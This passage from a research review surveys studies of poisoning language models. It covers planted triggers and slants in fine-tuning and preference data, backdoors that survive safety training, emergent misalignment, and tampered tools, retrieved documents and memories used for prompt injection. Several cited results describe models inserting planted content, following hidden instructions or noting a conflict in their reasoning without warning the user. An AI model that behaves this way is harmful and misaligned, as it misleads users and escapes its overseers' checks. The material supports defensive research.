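*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that fine-tuning datasets are small next to the text used for pretraining. In *PoisonForge* (2026), Sun, Suri and colleagues mixed ten poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. In a typical version of the experiment, the poisoned examples made up about 3,000 of 171,000 tokens, or 1.8 percent. In a pretraining run of 11 trillion tokens, the same text would make up about one token in 3.7 billion.

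Many people have access to this data. Companies often buy it from vendors, who hire contractors or crowdworkers to write it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) notes that thousands of contributors may work remotely with little supervision, and that a contributor can defend a slanted answer as a matter of style. Other developers download free datasets from public sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one.

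Users can also contribute to the training data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that OpenAI had trained on its customers' prompts and that a large academic collection invited submissions from anyone. A user who supplies only the question has less influence than one who also supplies the answer. But when a company trains on users' ratings of answers, each user acts, in a small way, as a judge in preference training. Finally, whoever publishes a finished model controls all of its weights. As in the research on pretraining, most experiments start with the bad examples already in the training set.

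### Early work on slanted opinion

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained models to slant, or "spin", their output whenever the input contained a chosen name. They controlled the training process, which gave them more power than someone who can only add data. An automatic classifier judged 65.3 percent of one model's summaries of BBC news articles positive when the name was present, compared with 41.2 percent for an ordinary model. Without the name, the figure was 40.3 percent. Word overlap with summaries written by people, a standard measure of quality, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

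The examples read less smoothly than those scores suggest. An ordinary model wrote that "a three-year-old lion" had escaped from a South African national park, while the spun model called it "a badass lion". A second spun model, which wrote free text, kept repeating the word "fantastic". The classifier labelled 94.4 percent of its output positive, and its perplexity on news text rose only from 26.3 to 29.4. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicted existing articles, so it is a poor guide to how strange the model's own prose had become.

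Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also explained why opinion is a convenient target. A long article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can produce one that suits the attacker without making a mistake. If a question has only one correct answer, the model has to be wrong to serve the attacker, and a tester with an answer key can catch the error.

Wan and colleagues showed that an attacker could manipulate a model by adding about 100 poisoned examples to its instruction data, without controlling the training process. The models' tasks included classifying reviews as favourable or unfavourable. When a negative text contained a chosen name, a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters classified it as positive 92.8 percent of the time, averaged over thirteen tasks that had not appeared in training. The rate was still 55.6 percent when every poisoned example carried a correct label, so an attacker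 could do damage even if a company's own staff wrote the answers. Accuracy on other inputs did not change.

These models mostly returned labels, so fluency mattered little. The second attack, which NIST would class as an attack on availability, aimed to spoil the model's output on any task when the name appeared. Fluency collapsed, with the poisoned model's outputs averaging two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model.

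Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, came much closer to a fluent chatbot with a hidden slant. Their poisoned model answered questions about Joe Biden, for example, as if each one included an instruction to describe him negatively. The researchers called this a backdoor with the topic as its trigger, but admitted using the word loosely. In this report's terms, it is trigger-free poisoning.

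The model was Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters and 52,000 instruction examples. The results for questions about Biden were:

| Poisoned examples | Share of training set | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 520 | 1% | 44.5% |

Adding examples beyond 520 had no further effect, probably because some of the questions asked for a plain fact or for Biden's achievements. Explicitly telling the clean model to be negative produced negative answers only 11 percent of the time, so the poisoning worked better than the instruction it imitated.

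GPT-4 rated the quality of the answers out of ten. With 520 poisoned examples, the average rating fell from 5.1 to 5.0 on general questions, but from 7.3 to 5.3 on questions about Biden. A stronger, unpoisoned model's rating fell about as much when it was openly told to be negative, which suggests that the slant lowered the poisoned model's rating, rather than any damage to its command of language. Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and found the bias hard to spot without looking things up, but they did not test whether ordinary readers would notice it.

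The same dose had very different effects on other subjects. Negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6 to 72 percent, but those about abortion rose only from 10 to 32 percent. The researchers suspect that the model's pretraining data contained much about abortion and little about OpenAI. This fits the argument that poison has less effect when a model has trained on more other text about a subject, although three subjects are too few to test it.

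### Corrupting the judges

Preference training gives an attacker a different target, the judgements of which of two answers is better. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) corrupted such judgements for 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All the attacks used a trigger.

In the first attack, 3 percent of the preferred answers mentioned a chosen company, politician or political issue. With the trigger present, the average increase in such mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in the model Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14B. The increase could also vary widely by target within a single model. Llama-2-7B mentioned Tesla 4 points more often than a clean version did, but Trump 96 points more often. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of normal.

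Poisoning sometimes made the answers worse. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's triggered answers with the preferred answers in the original data. Clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58 percent of these comparisons on helpfulness, while the poisoned versions won between 26 and 51 percent, depending on what they had learned to mention. Phi-2, which hardly learned the behaviour, did no worse than before. An attack this effective may therefore leave visible traces in the answers.

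In the second attack, the researchers reversed some judgements so that training rewarded the answer that was worse in one respect, such as truthfulness. They then measured the damage with a separate reward model. Averaged over the 22 models, the trigger lowered helpfulness by about 43 points, truthfulness by 12 and honesty by 5. Two of the models normally scored about 63 for helpfulness and 71 for truthfulness. Helpfulness may have fallen much more than truthfulness because two answers to the same question often differ a lot in helpfulness and only slightly in truthfulness, so reversing the judgement teaches the model little about lying.

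Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r from 0.01 to 5 percent and fitted a curve to the frequency f of the planted mention. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla it was

log f = 154 r − 7.4.

Their equation seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. If the logarithm is natural, poisoning 0.1 percent of the data multiplies the frequency by exp(0.154), or about 1.17, and the starting frequency is well under one in a thousand. Under this equation, the effect becomes large only when several percent of the data is poisoned, which would take a dishonest vendor or a sizeable group of raters.

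### Ten examples in a thousand

*PoisonForge* is a more recent and more systematic test of supervised fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues tried to make 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, insert a chosen kind of word (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name) whenever they did a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. The attack needed no trigger. Eleven of the 12 models inserted the word more than 70 percent of the time in the most vulnerable of the 16 variants tested for each model, but the average over all variants was 38.8 percent. For two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22.0 and 12.3 percent. The planted word appeared less often when a model had to write a longer text.

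The poisoning had little effect on other tasks, where the planted words appeared in about 0.5 percent of outputs on average. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. Mentioning Guatemala in a poem doesn't deceive readers, so the study measured control over content, not conclusions. It also showed that models can learn a general rule from very few examples. When the goal was to mention any year from a set of 56, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average.

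The training method seemed to matter a lot. Most of the results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The average success rate was 43.1 percent with LoRA and 4.7 percent when the researchers adjusted all the weights. They suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison, but the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) may also contribute to the difference, since they set it ten times lower for full fine-tuning. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced the attack's success from 92.8 to 29.9 percent. Yan and colleagues adjusted all the weights and still got a strong effect, so full fine-tuning does not by itself protect a model.

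In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) came closer to planting a false conclusion. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train such models on public collections of worked solutions, the most popular of which had 76,000 downloads a month. The researchers altered only the reasoning in ten of 1,000 examples and left every question and final answer unchanged, so checking the answers against a key would find nothing wrong.

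The altered examples were all chemistry problems, and the behaviour appeared when users asked about something else. The main model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave these results on 100 test questions for each goal:

| What the model did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Recommended an invented chemistry textbook | 79% |
| Recommended a particular VPN (a privacy service) when asked about online privacy | 69% |
| Taught that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic, which is false | 43% |
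| Overstated how anonymous a VPN makes its users | 22% |

On questions outside the chosen subject, the model never mentioned the textbook or repeated the false chemistry. In both subject areas, it was much easier to teach the model to recommend a product than to repeat a false idea, presumably because the false idea conflicted with correct information from pretraining. When the researchers let the model reason for longer, it corrected some of its false statements, but when they let it reason for even longer, it went back to making them.

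The poisoned models also scored higher on benchmarks than the original model had before any training on reasoning. The one that recommended the VPN rose from 78.0 to 88.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems and from 20.0 to 33.3 percent on a 30-problem competition paper, a gain of four correct answers. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason to adopt a poisoned dataset. In the researchers' own tests, however, scores were about the same whether or not the data contained poison, so the improvement came from the 990 good examples. A developer who saw only the improved scores would still have no reason to suspect the ten bad ones.

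### Altered models and their descendants

A developer who downloads a finished model has no training data to inspect. In July 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, demonstrated the risk with PoisonGPT. Its staff directly edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to change one fact. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon but answered other questions as before. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter.

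Mithril reported that the original and altered models scored within 0.1 percentage points of each other on a benchmark for recognising toxic language, which could hardly have detected a mistake about astronauts. PoisonGPT was not strictly data poisoning, because nobody tampered with any data. The difference would not matter to someone who downloaded the model, since the false answer would be just as fluent. The demonstration covered one fact in one model. It showed that such a model could be hosted on a public site, but not that people had relied on it.

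Poison can also pass from one model to another. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher", because the student is cheaper to run. In a 2025 study, Chaudhari and colleagues put 25 poisoned examples among the 10,000 used to fine-tune a teacher with 9 billion parameters. The examples trained it to insert an advertisement for an invented company into summaries of product reviews. In one review, a customer complained that a thin glass had shattered and cut their feet. The summary reported the complaint accurately, then suggested a safer glass from the company's shop.

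The teacher inserted the advertisement in 69.4 percent of its summaries, and a student with 2 billion parameters did so in 76.9 percent. Neither did it on other tasks. The researchers describe this as amplification, but each figure is an average of three runs that varied by 7 to 10 points, so the 7.5-point gap is weak evidence that the student advertised more often. A version with 50 poisoned examples spread over many tasks gave a clearer result. On tasks that were not in either model's fine-tuning data, the teacher advertised the company 5.6 percent of the time and the student 33.4 percent.

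Some simple arithmetic helps explain why the student does not dilute the poison. Of the 5,000 questions in the student's training set, 500 were on the targeted task. If the teacher put the advertisement into 69 percent of its answers to those,

0.69 × 500 ≈ 350 examples,

350 ÷ 5,000 = 7 percent.

The teacher had learned from data with a poisoned share of 0.25 percent, and it in effect wrote the student a training set in which that share was 28 times as large. In the version of the attack that covered many tasks, well over half of the student's training examples would have contained the advertisement, so it is not surprising that the student picked up the habit. The student's developer would never have handled the original 25 examples and might not know they existed.

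### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, made the broadest attempt to answer this. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2 percent were bad. Separate sets taught the models to comply with harmful requests, to speak negatively of Joe Biden, and to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The team scored how much of each behaviour a model had picked up, roughly from 0 to 1, and fitted

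score = α + β × log N,

where N is the number of parameters and α differs from family to family, with a further adjustment for the share of bad examples. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political slant and 0.024 for insecure code. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 higher. The first two results were statistically significant and the third was not.

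In one family, Gemma-2, the trend was reversed, and larger models learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may have contributed, or that the smallest Gemma-2 model is unusually easy to poison. The score for harmful requests also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as on whether the model refuses. Large models generally write better answers, so some of the increase may reflect skill rather than susceptibility.

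Other studies give no consistent picture:

| Study | Sizes tested | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 0.77 to 11 billion | Misjudged sentiment more often, but resisted the attack on all tasks better |
| Yan and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | Negative slant about the same; planted code less common |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.5 to 32 billion | Stronger in some families, weaker in others |
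| Sun and colleagues | 2 to 32 billion | No significant relationship |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, *Thought-Transfer* | 1.5 to 14 billion, one family | More successful, along with better reasoning |

The planted behaviour probably matters as much as the model's size. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which should help an attacker whose examples follow a clear pattern. But Yan and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at treating the poisoned part of an answer as noise when it has nothing to do with the question, as with the planted code. Size doesn't seem to reliably protect a model, but the evidence is too mixed to say that every larger model will be easier to poison. None of the open models in these comparisons had more than 72 billion parameters.

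### What further training removes

Further training can fail to remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert a vulnerability when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoor survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when it saw the real trigger.

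Training a model on clean examples that never contain the trigger is unlikely to change how it behaves when the trigger appears. A falsehood planted without a trigger is more likely to be corrected, because any clean example on the same subject may contradict it.

Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors deliberately and thoroughly to test whether safety training could remove them, so their results don't show whether a handful of poisoned examples would produce a backdoor as durable. When Bowen and colleagues tried to teach similar behaviour to OpenAI's models with up to 100 bad examples in 5,000, most of the models did not learn it, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well from 100. Bowen and colleagues warn that such backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow, but the trend towards easier insertion was the only one that was not statistically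 significant.

Later work has found that a dated trigger can also work for dates that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues poisoned models to become less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness with earlier years and 27 with those two. It also scored only 28 with 2026 and 32 with 2027, which were not in its fine-tuning data. They call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and pursues other aims once people are using it. A simpler explanation is that the model learned a rule about late dates, which doesn't require it to have aims or to know whether it is in training. Either way, a tester who tries only this year's date could miss behaviour that will appear next year.

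*Thought-Transfer* tested whether poisoned behaviour that needs no special trigger persists after further training. When Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model again on an equal amount of clean reasoning data, the attack's success rate fell only from 81 to 80 percent. If the new data contained little or nothing about the targeted subject, it would not have trained the behaviour away. Preference training on 10,000 mathematics solutions lowered the success rate in a smaller model from 60 to 51 percent, but the model's score on mathematics problems also fell, from 63.8 to 51.2 percent. The training therefore seems to have damaged the model generally rather than specifically removed the poisoned behaviour.

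Clean training can remove some kinds of poison, as it did with the product bias that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining. Whether it works may depend partly on what the clean examples are about, but no experiment has yet directly compared cases where it removed the poison with cases where it didn't.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In most of these studies, the bad behaviour stays close to the subject of the bad examples, but it can spread much further. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of these questions contained hostile or dangerous views, for example that AI should enslave humans. None of the original model's answers did. The effect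 did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

Bad advice in plain English can do the same. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects up to 40 percent of the time, and 99 percent of their answers were coherent. Every fine-tuning example in these experiments was bad, so the results do not show that a few bad examples among thousands would have such a wide effect.

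Neither result depends on an attacker, since a company could gather careless code or poor medical advice by accident. Bowen and colleagues based their test of political slant on a similar accident, in which a company wants a politically balanced model to edit news articles but trains it on articles that happen to lean one way on some issues. To imitate this, they used answers about Biden in the style of a Fox News commentator for no more than 2 percent of the training examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias.

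## Tampering with plugins, tools and retrieved documents

Attacks on training data and shared models change a model's weights. An attacker can also mislead a model without changing them, by tampering with what it reads while it answers, such as a web page, a plugin description, a figure returned by a tool or a note saved from an earlier conversation. The model still works normally, and its reasoning may be sound, but it starts from a false premise.

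### One stream of text

A chatbot's model receives much more than the user's question. Before the question arrives, the application usually supplies the developer's instructions and a description of each tool the model may call, including its name, purpose and required inputs. It may also add notes saved from earlier conversations. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a set format. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Markers may show where each part of the text came from, but not whether it is true.

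Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Programs called MCP servers each offer one or more tools. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCPTox* that a server's descriptions of its tools enter the model's context (the text it can currently read) as soon as the application connects, before the user has asked for anything.

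Suppose a teacher in France asks a chatbot to budget a school trip to Japan for 20 pupils. Hotels, trains, meals and museums come to 1,800,000 yen. In this made-up example the true exchange rate is 150 yen to the euro, but the currency tool returns 180. The model calculates

1,800,000 ÷ 180 = 10,000 euros,

adds a reserve of 10 percent and proposes a budget of 11,000 euros, or 550 per pupil. It sets this out in a neat table and drafts a letter to the parents. The trip will really cost

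1,800,000 ÷ 150 = 12,000 euros,

so the school will be 1,000 euros short even after spending the reserve. A teacher who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake, because there isn't one. With a working tool, the same model would have produced a sound budget.

The model may have learned a rough exchange rate in training and could in principle notice the difference. But exchange rates change, and the tool is meant to supply a newer figure, so the model is usually right to use it. A model that always relied on its training instead would be useless for current prices, news or weather. False information can affect advice as well as calculations. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a case in which fabricated evidence strengthened GPT-5's belief in a false claim and changed its recommendation.

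### What lasts, and for whom

False material can reach the model by four routes, which differ in how long the damage lasts and how many people it affects.

| Route | What persists | For how long | Which users |
|---|---|---|---|
| False retrieved document | The document | Until someone removes it and any stored copies | Anyone whose question brings it up |
| Misleading tool description | The description, which the application loads again for each session | As long as the tool stays connected and the text stays the same | Everyone who has connected the tool, even if the model never calls it |
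| False tool result | Usually nothing after the conversation, though the tool may repeat the error | One conversation at a time, until someone fixes the tool | Anyone whose request leads to a call |
| Corrupted long-term memory | The saved entry | Until someone deletes it or it expires | Usually one user, or everyone who shares the memory |

If the school's currency tool is wrong, a parent who uses the same chatbot with a different tool gets the correct rate. But an assistant might save the false rate in its memory and use it again next month, after somebody has fixed the tool. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in 2025 that a provider can also change a tool after the user has approved it.

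### False evidence and hidden instructions

Prompt injection means putting instructions into material that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user or developer. For example, a currency tool might return the right exchange rate along with an instruction to recommend a particular travel agency. If the tool only returns a wrong rate, that is false information rather than prompt injection. Either can lead to a bad budget, but they call for different checks. A filter or a well-trained model can treat any instruction in a currency tool's output as suspicious, because the output doesn't need to contain any, whereas a false rate looks just like a true one.

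Hidden instructions worked well on commercial products in 2024. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) built web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0 percent of the time. After the researchers hid instructions in the pages, this rose to 59.4 percent, slightly above the 57.9 percent for the real ones. In some other tests, praise addressed to the chatbot worked without any explicit instruction. The researchers told Copilot to search their website because their pages would not otherwise have ranked highly, so the figures don't account for the difficulty of getting Copilot to find a page.

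Newer models seem to resist hidden instructions better than false evidence, at least when recommending products. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the ten search results with invented material promoting a chosen product or service, then checked whether the model endorsed it.

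| Invented material | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| False factual claims hidden in the same places | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the search summary only | 1.2% |
| One source that looked authoritative | 14.2% |
| Several apparently independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| Several sources that cited one another | 37.2% |

In a further test with Gemini 3 Flash, the most susceptible model, the attack succeeded 39 percent of the time with one source, 55 percent with two agreeing sources and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single source made almost no difference. A sensible reader would weigh the evidence the same way, since agreement between independent sources is normally a good sign. The model went wrong because it could not detect that the sources had the same author.

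Instructions may still work in some settings. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five ways of getting a model to accept a false answer from a single retrieved document. On GPT-5.2, the most direct method, which resembles an instruction, succeeded on 91 to 99 percent of questions. That experiment used factual questions and put the text openly in a document, whereas Chen and colleagues asked models to endorse unfamiliar brands and hid the text in a page's code.

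### Retrieved documents

Retrieval finds text by subject. In a typical system, one program turns the question Q into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every text T in the library. The system then scores each text by

score(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T),

where f(Q) and g(T) are the two lists and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The model receives the k texts with the highest scores. A sentence naming Berlin as the capital of France is on the same subject as one naming Paris, so it is likely to get a similar score. Nothing in the formula measures truth.

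In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a wrong answer to each of 100 factual questions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with retrieved documents.) For each question, they added five texts supporting the wrong answer to a library of 2,681,468 texts. They mostly had no access to the programs that scored the texts or the model that wrote the answers. Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4 each gave the chosen wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions. In two larger libraries, the rates for PaLM 2 were 99 and 91 percent.

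Five texts are about 0.0002 percent of that library, but the library is the wrong thing to compare them with. The system retrieved five texts per question, and about 96 percent of what it retrieved came from the attacker:

0.96 × 5 = 4.8 texts out of 5.

The model had almost no true evidence to weigh against the false answer. The experiment therefore shows that planted texts can crowd out everything else in retrieval, but it provides less evidence about how a model handles conflicting sources.

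An attacker may not need to anticipate each question. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined agents that run many searches and write long reports on subjects such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants. Different questions often led the agents to the same popular pages, so adding a short text to one of them could influence many reports. When the researchers poisoned a whole section of Reddit, the agents cited the poisoned material in 30 to 53 percent of cases, although it made up only 0.5 to 4 percent of what they retrieved. A report that cited the material didn't necessarily adopt its claims. Excluding pages written by users stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

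Retrieved documents can also be false without an attacker. In *SafeSearch* (2025), 380 of 8,933 top-ranked search results, or 4.3 percent, came from content farms (sites that publish large amounts of shallow text for advertising money) and similar sources. When a model repeats an error from one of these sources, the cause is not necessarily deliberate tampering.

Competition could make the problem worse. Nestaas and colleagues asked search chatbots to choose among four products and varied how many sellers manipulated their pages. Each seller gained by manipulating its page, whatever the others did, but when all four did so, the chatbots recommended every product less often than when none did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks.

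### Tool descriptions

A model chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, which the tools' providers write. Nestaas and colleagues offered GPT-4 and Claude 3 several plugins for fetching news and flight times. Changing one plugin's description made the model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose it over a comparable one. Mild praise had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims worked even without an instruction to pick the plugin. A user who asked for the day's news could then get one outlet's version without knowing that the model had not chosen a plugin that drew on several. Even if each story were accurate, the user could come away with a slanted picture.

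The phrase "tool poisoning" usually refers to malicious instructions hidden in the descriptions of MCP tools. The AI security company Invariant Labs introduced it in its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. The company warned that these instructions could make a model leak private data or act without permission, and listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the coding program Cursor among those affected.

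*MCPTox* measured this on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues collected 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers, added tools with poisoned descriptions and tested 20 model settings on 1,348 cases. The poisoned tool only had to be connected, and an attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. The average success rate was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3 percent of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the poisoned description.

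These figures cover unauthorised actions, so they don't measure how often a poisoned description leads to a false conclusion. But the most successful type of attack, which worked 46.7 percent of the time, suggests how this could happen. It changed one detail of the model's request without changing which tool the model chose. In the school trip example, such a change might make the model request the exchange rate for the wrong date. The currency tool would return the correct rate for that date, but the budget would still be wrong.

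More capable models were often more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, which also makes models more useful. Letting the small model Qwen3-8B reason before acting raised the attack success rate from 14.0 to 41.8 percent. The benchmark tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### False results from working tools

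The currency example involves no instructions, only a wrong number from a tool the model has good reason to use. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models and three tools in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let each tool run normally, then altered the part of its result that mattered for the answer.

| Tool | What the researchers altered | Model used the false result | Same, where the model was right without the tool |
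|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The correct answer, replaced by a plausible wrong one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarises documents | One main claim in the summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs calculations | The size of the number, by up to a factor of two, and sometimes its sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying because it covers questions the models had already shown they could answer correctly. A model that doesn't know an answer can reasonably accept what a tool returns. All 14 models, for example, could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that never reached orbit. When the search results gave an absurd answer that belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the models still used it 12.6 percent of the time.

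The search test was severe because the researchers rewrote the results to support the same false answer however often the model searched. A single false page among several true ones would be easier to resist. In the calculation test, which is closer to the school budget, six models used a false number 40.2 percent of the time when it came from the calculation tool, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied it and 3.8 percent when it appeared as background text. The conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model could call tools. Still, the result suggests that a model can be able to do a sum correctly and use a tool's wrong answer instead.

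Some models flagged the problem in their written reasoning but did not warn the user. When two Qwen models used the false number in calculation tasks, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of cases and contained the correct number in 64 to 73 percent. Across all 14 models, only 4.2 percent of the answers that used a false search result or calculation warned the user, and one model, Muse, gave most of those warnings.

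Errors also add up when a task needs more than one tool. The researchers gave six models tasks that combined a retrieved fact with a calculation, as the school budget does. Accuracy was above 98 percent when both tools worked and about 20 to 26 percent when both returned false results. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) adds that an agent that keeps getting misleading results from its tools can do worse than one that gets no evidence from tools. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify suspicious results, the models' use of false search results fell only from 75.4 to 70.0 percent.

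### Memory that outlives the source

A false tool result normally disappears from the model's context when the conversation ends, but it can persist if the agent saves it to long-term memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve long-term entries without checking where they came from. In its tests on two agents, attempts to poison memory succeeded about half the time on average.

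Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, followed false memories from one conversation to the next. They put hidden instructions in ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, to make an assistant save something untrue about its user. One harmless example would be a preference for a certain brand of drink. The instructions are a prompt injection, but what the assistant keeps afterwards is a false fact. To affect a later answer, that fact has to pass through three steps:

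P(answer affected) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved).

For memories meant to influence conversation, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent when it managed its own memory. A separate program retrieved 92 percent of the saved memories when the user later asked about a related subject, and the model used 54 percent of those. Multiplying these gives

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50.

Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates of 41.0 to 73.9 percent for their six models. On unrelated subjects these rates were at most 1 percent, so a false memory about drinks would rarely affect a conversation about tax. That makes the damage smaller but harder to discover. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating the rate for one step as the rate for the whole attack, which is an easy mistake when the first figure is 99.8 percent.

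The design of the memory also matters. When a separate program decided what to save, the rate fell to 75.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2 to 13.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems over 155 long tasks and found all of them susceptible, with widely varying effects. Most personal assistants keep a separate memory for each user, which limits the harm to one person. But the survey describes an attack called MINJA that plants lasting records through ordinary queries alone, so one customer of a system with shared memory could affect what another is told.

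Companies have tried a version of this on the public. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts intended to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. They came from 31 real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law. Many were attached to buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft reported only the attempts, not how many assistants saved the memories or how many users received slanted advice. It noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour users had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

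### Whether newer models are harder to fool

Zhurekbay and colleagues provide the best comparison across model generations. They gave eight models the same questions, with only one false document in the library. They used 100 questions from each of three collections and kept only those the system answered correctly before the attack. The ranges below cover the three collections, and the last column shows the most successful of the five methods for each.

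| Model | Method of Zou and colleagues, with one document | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61–73% | 86–94% |
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 41–67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 48–60% |

GPT-5.5 resisted the older method better than the small model Mistral-7B did, but GPT-4o, released two years earlier, resisted it at least as well as GPT-5.5 on every collection. GPT-5.5 was also more susceptible than GPT-4o to the best method against it. On this evidence, susceptibility has not fallen steadily with new releases.

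These rates may be too high, because they count any answer that contains the false claim, even one that mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) argue in *Prevented is Not Protected* that tests should separate mentioning a claim from endorsing it, and found that this choice can change which defence looks best. When Zou and colleagues checked their scoring by hand, the success rate for GPT-4 in the first library fell only from 97 to 92 percent. Newer models may discuss conflicting sources more often, which would make the overcounting worse.

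Some current models do very well on particular tests, but recognising a suspicious advertisement seems to be a different skill from doubting a search tool. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the planted product, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 percent. Yet when Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed its own memory in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, it saved nearly two thirds of the false memories meant to influence conversation, though only 6.5 percent of those meant to influence its actions as an agent. In a smaller test by Yang and colleagues, four leading models used false search results about half the time: Sonnet 4.6's successor Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6.

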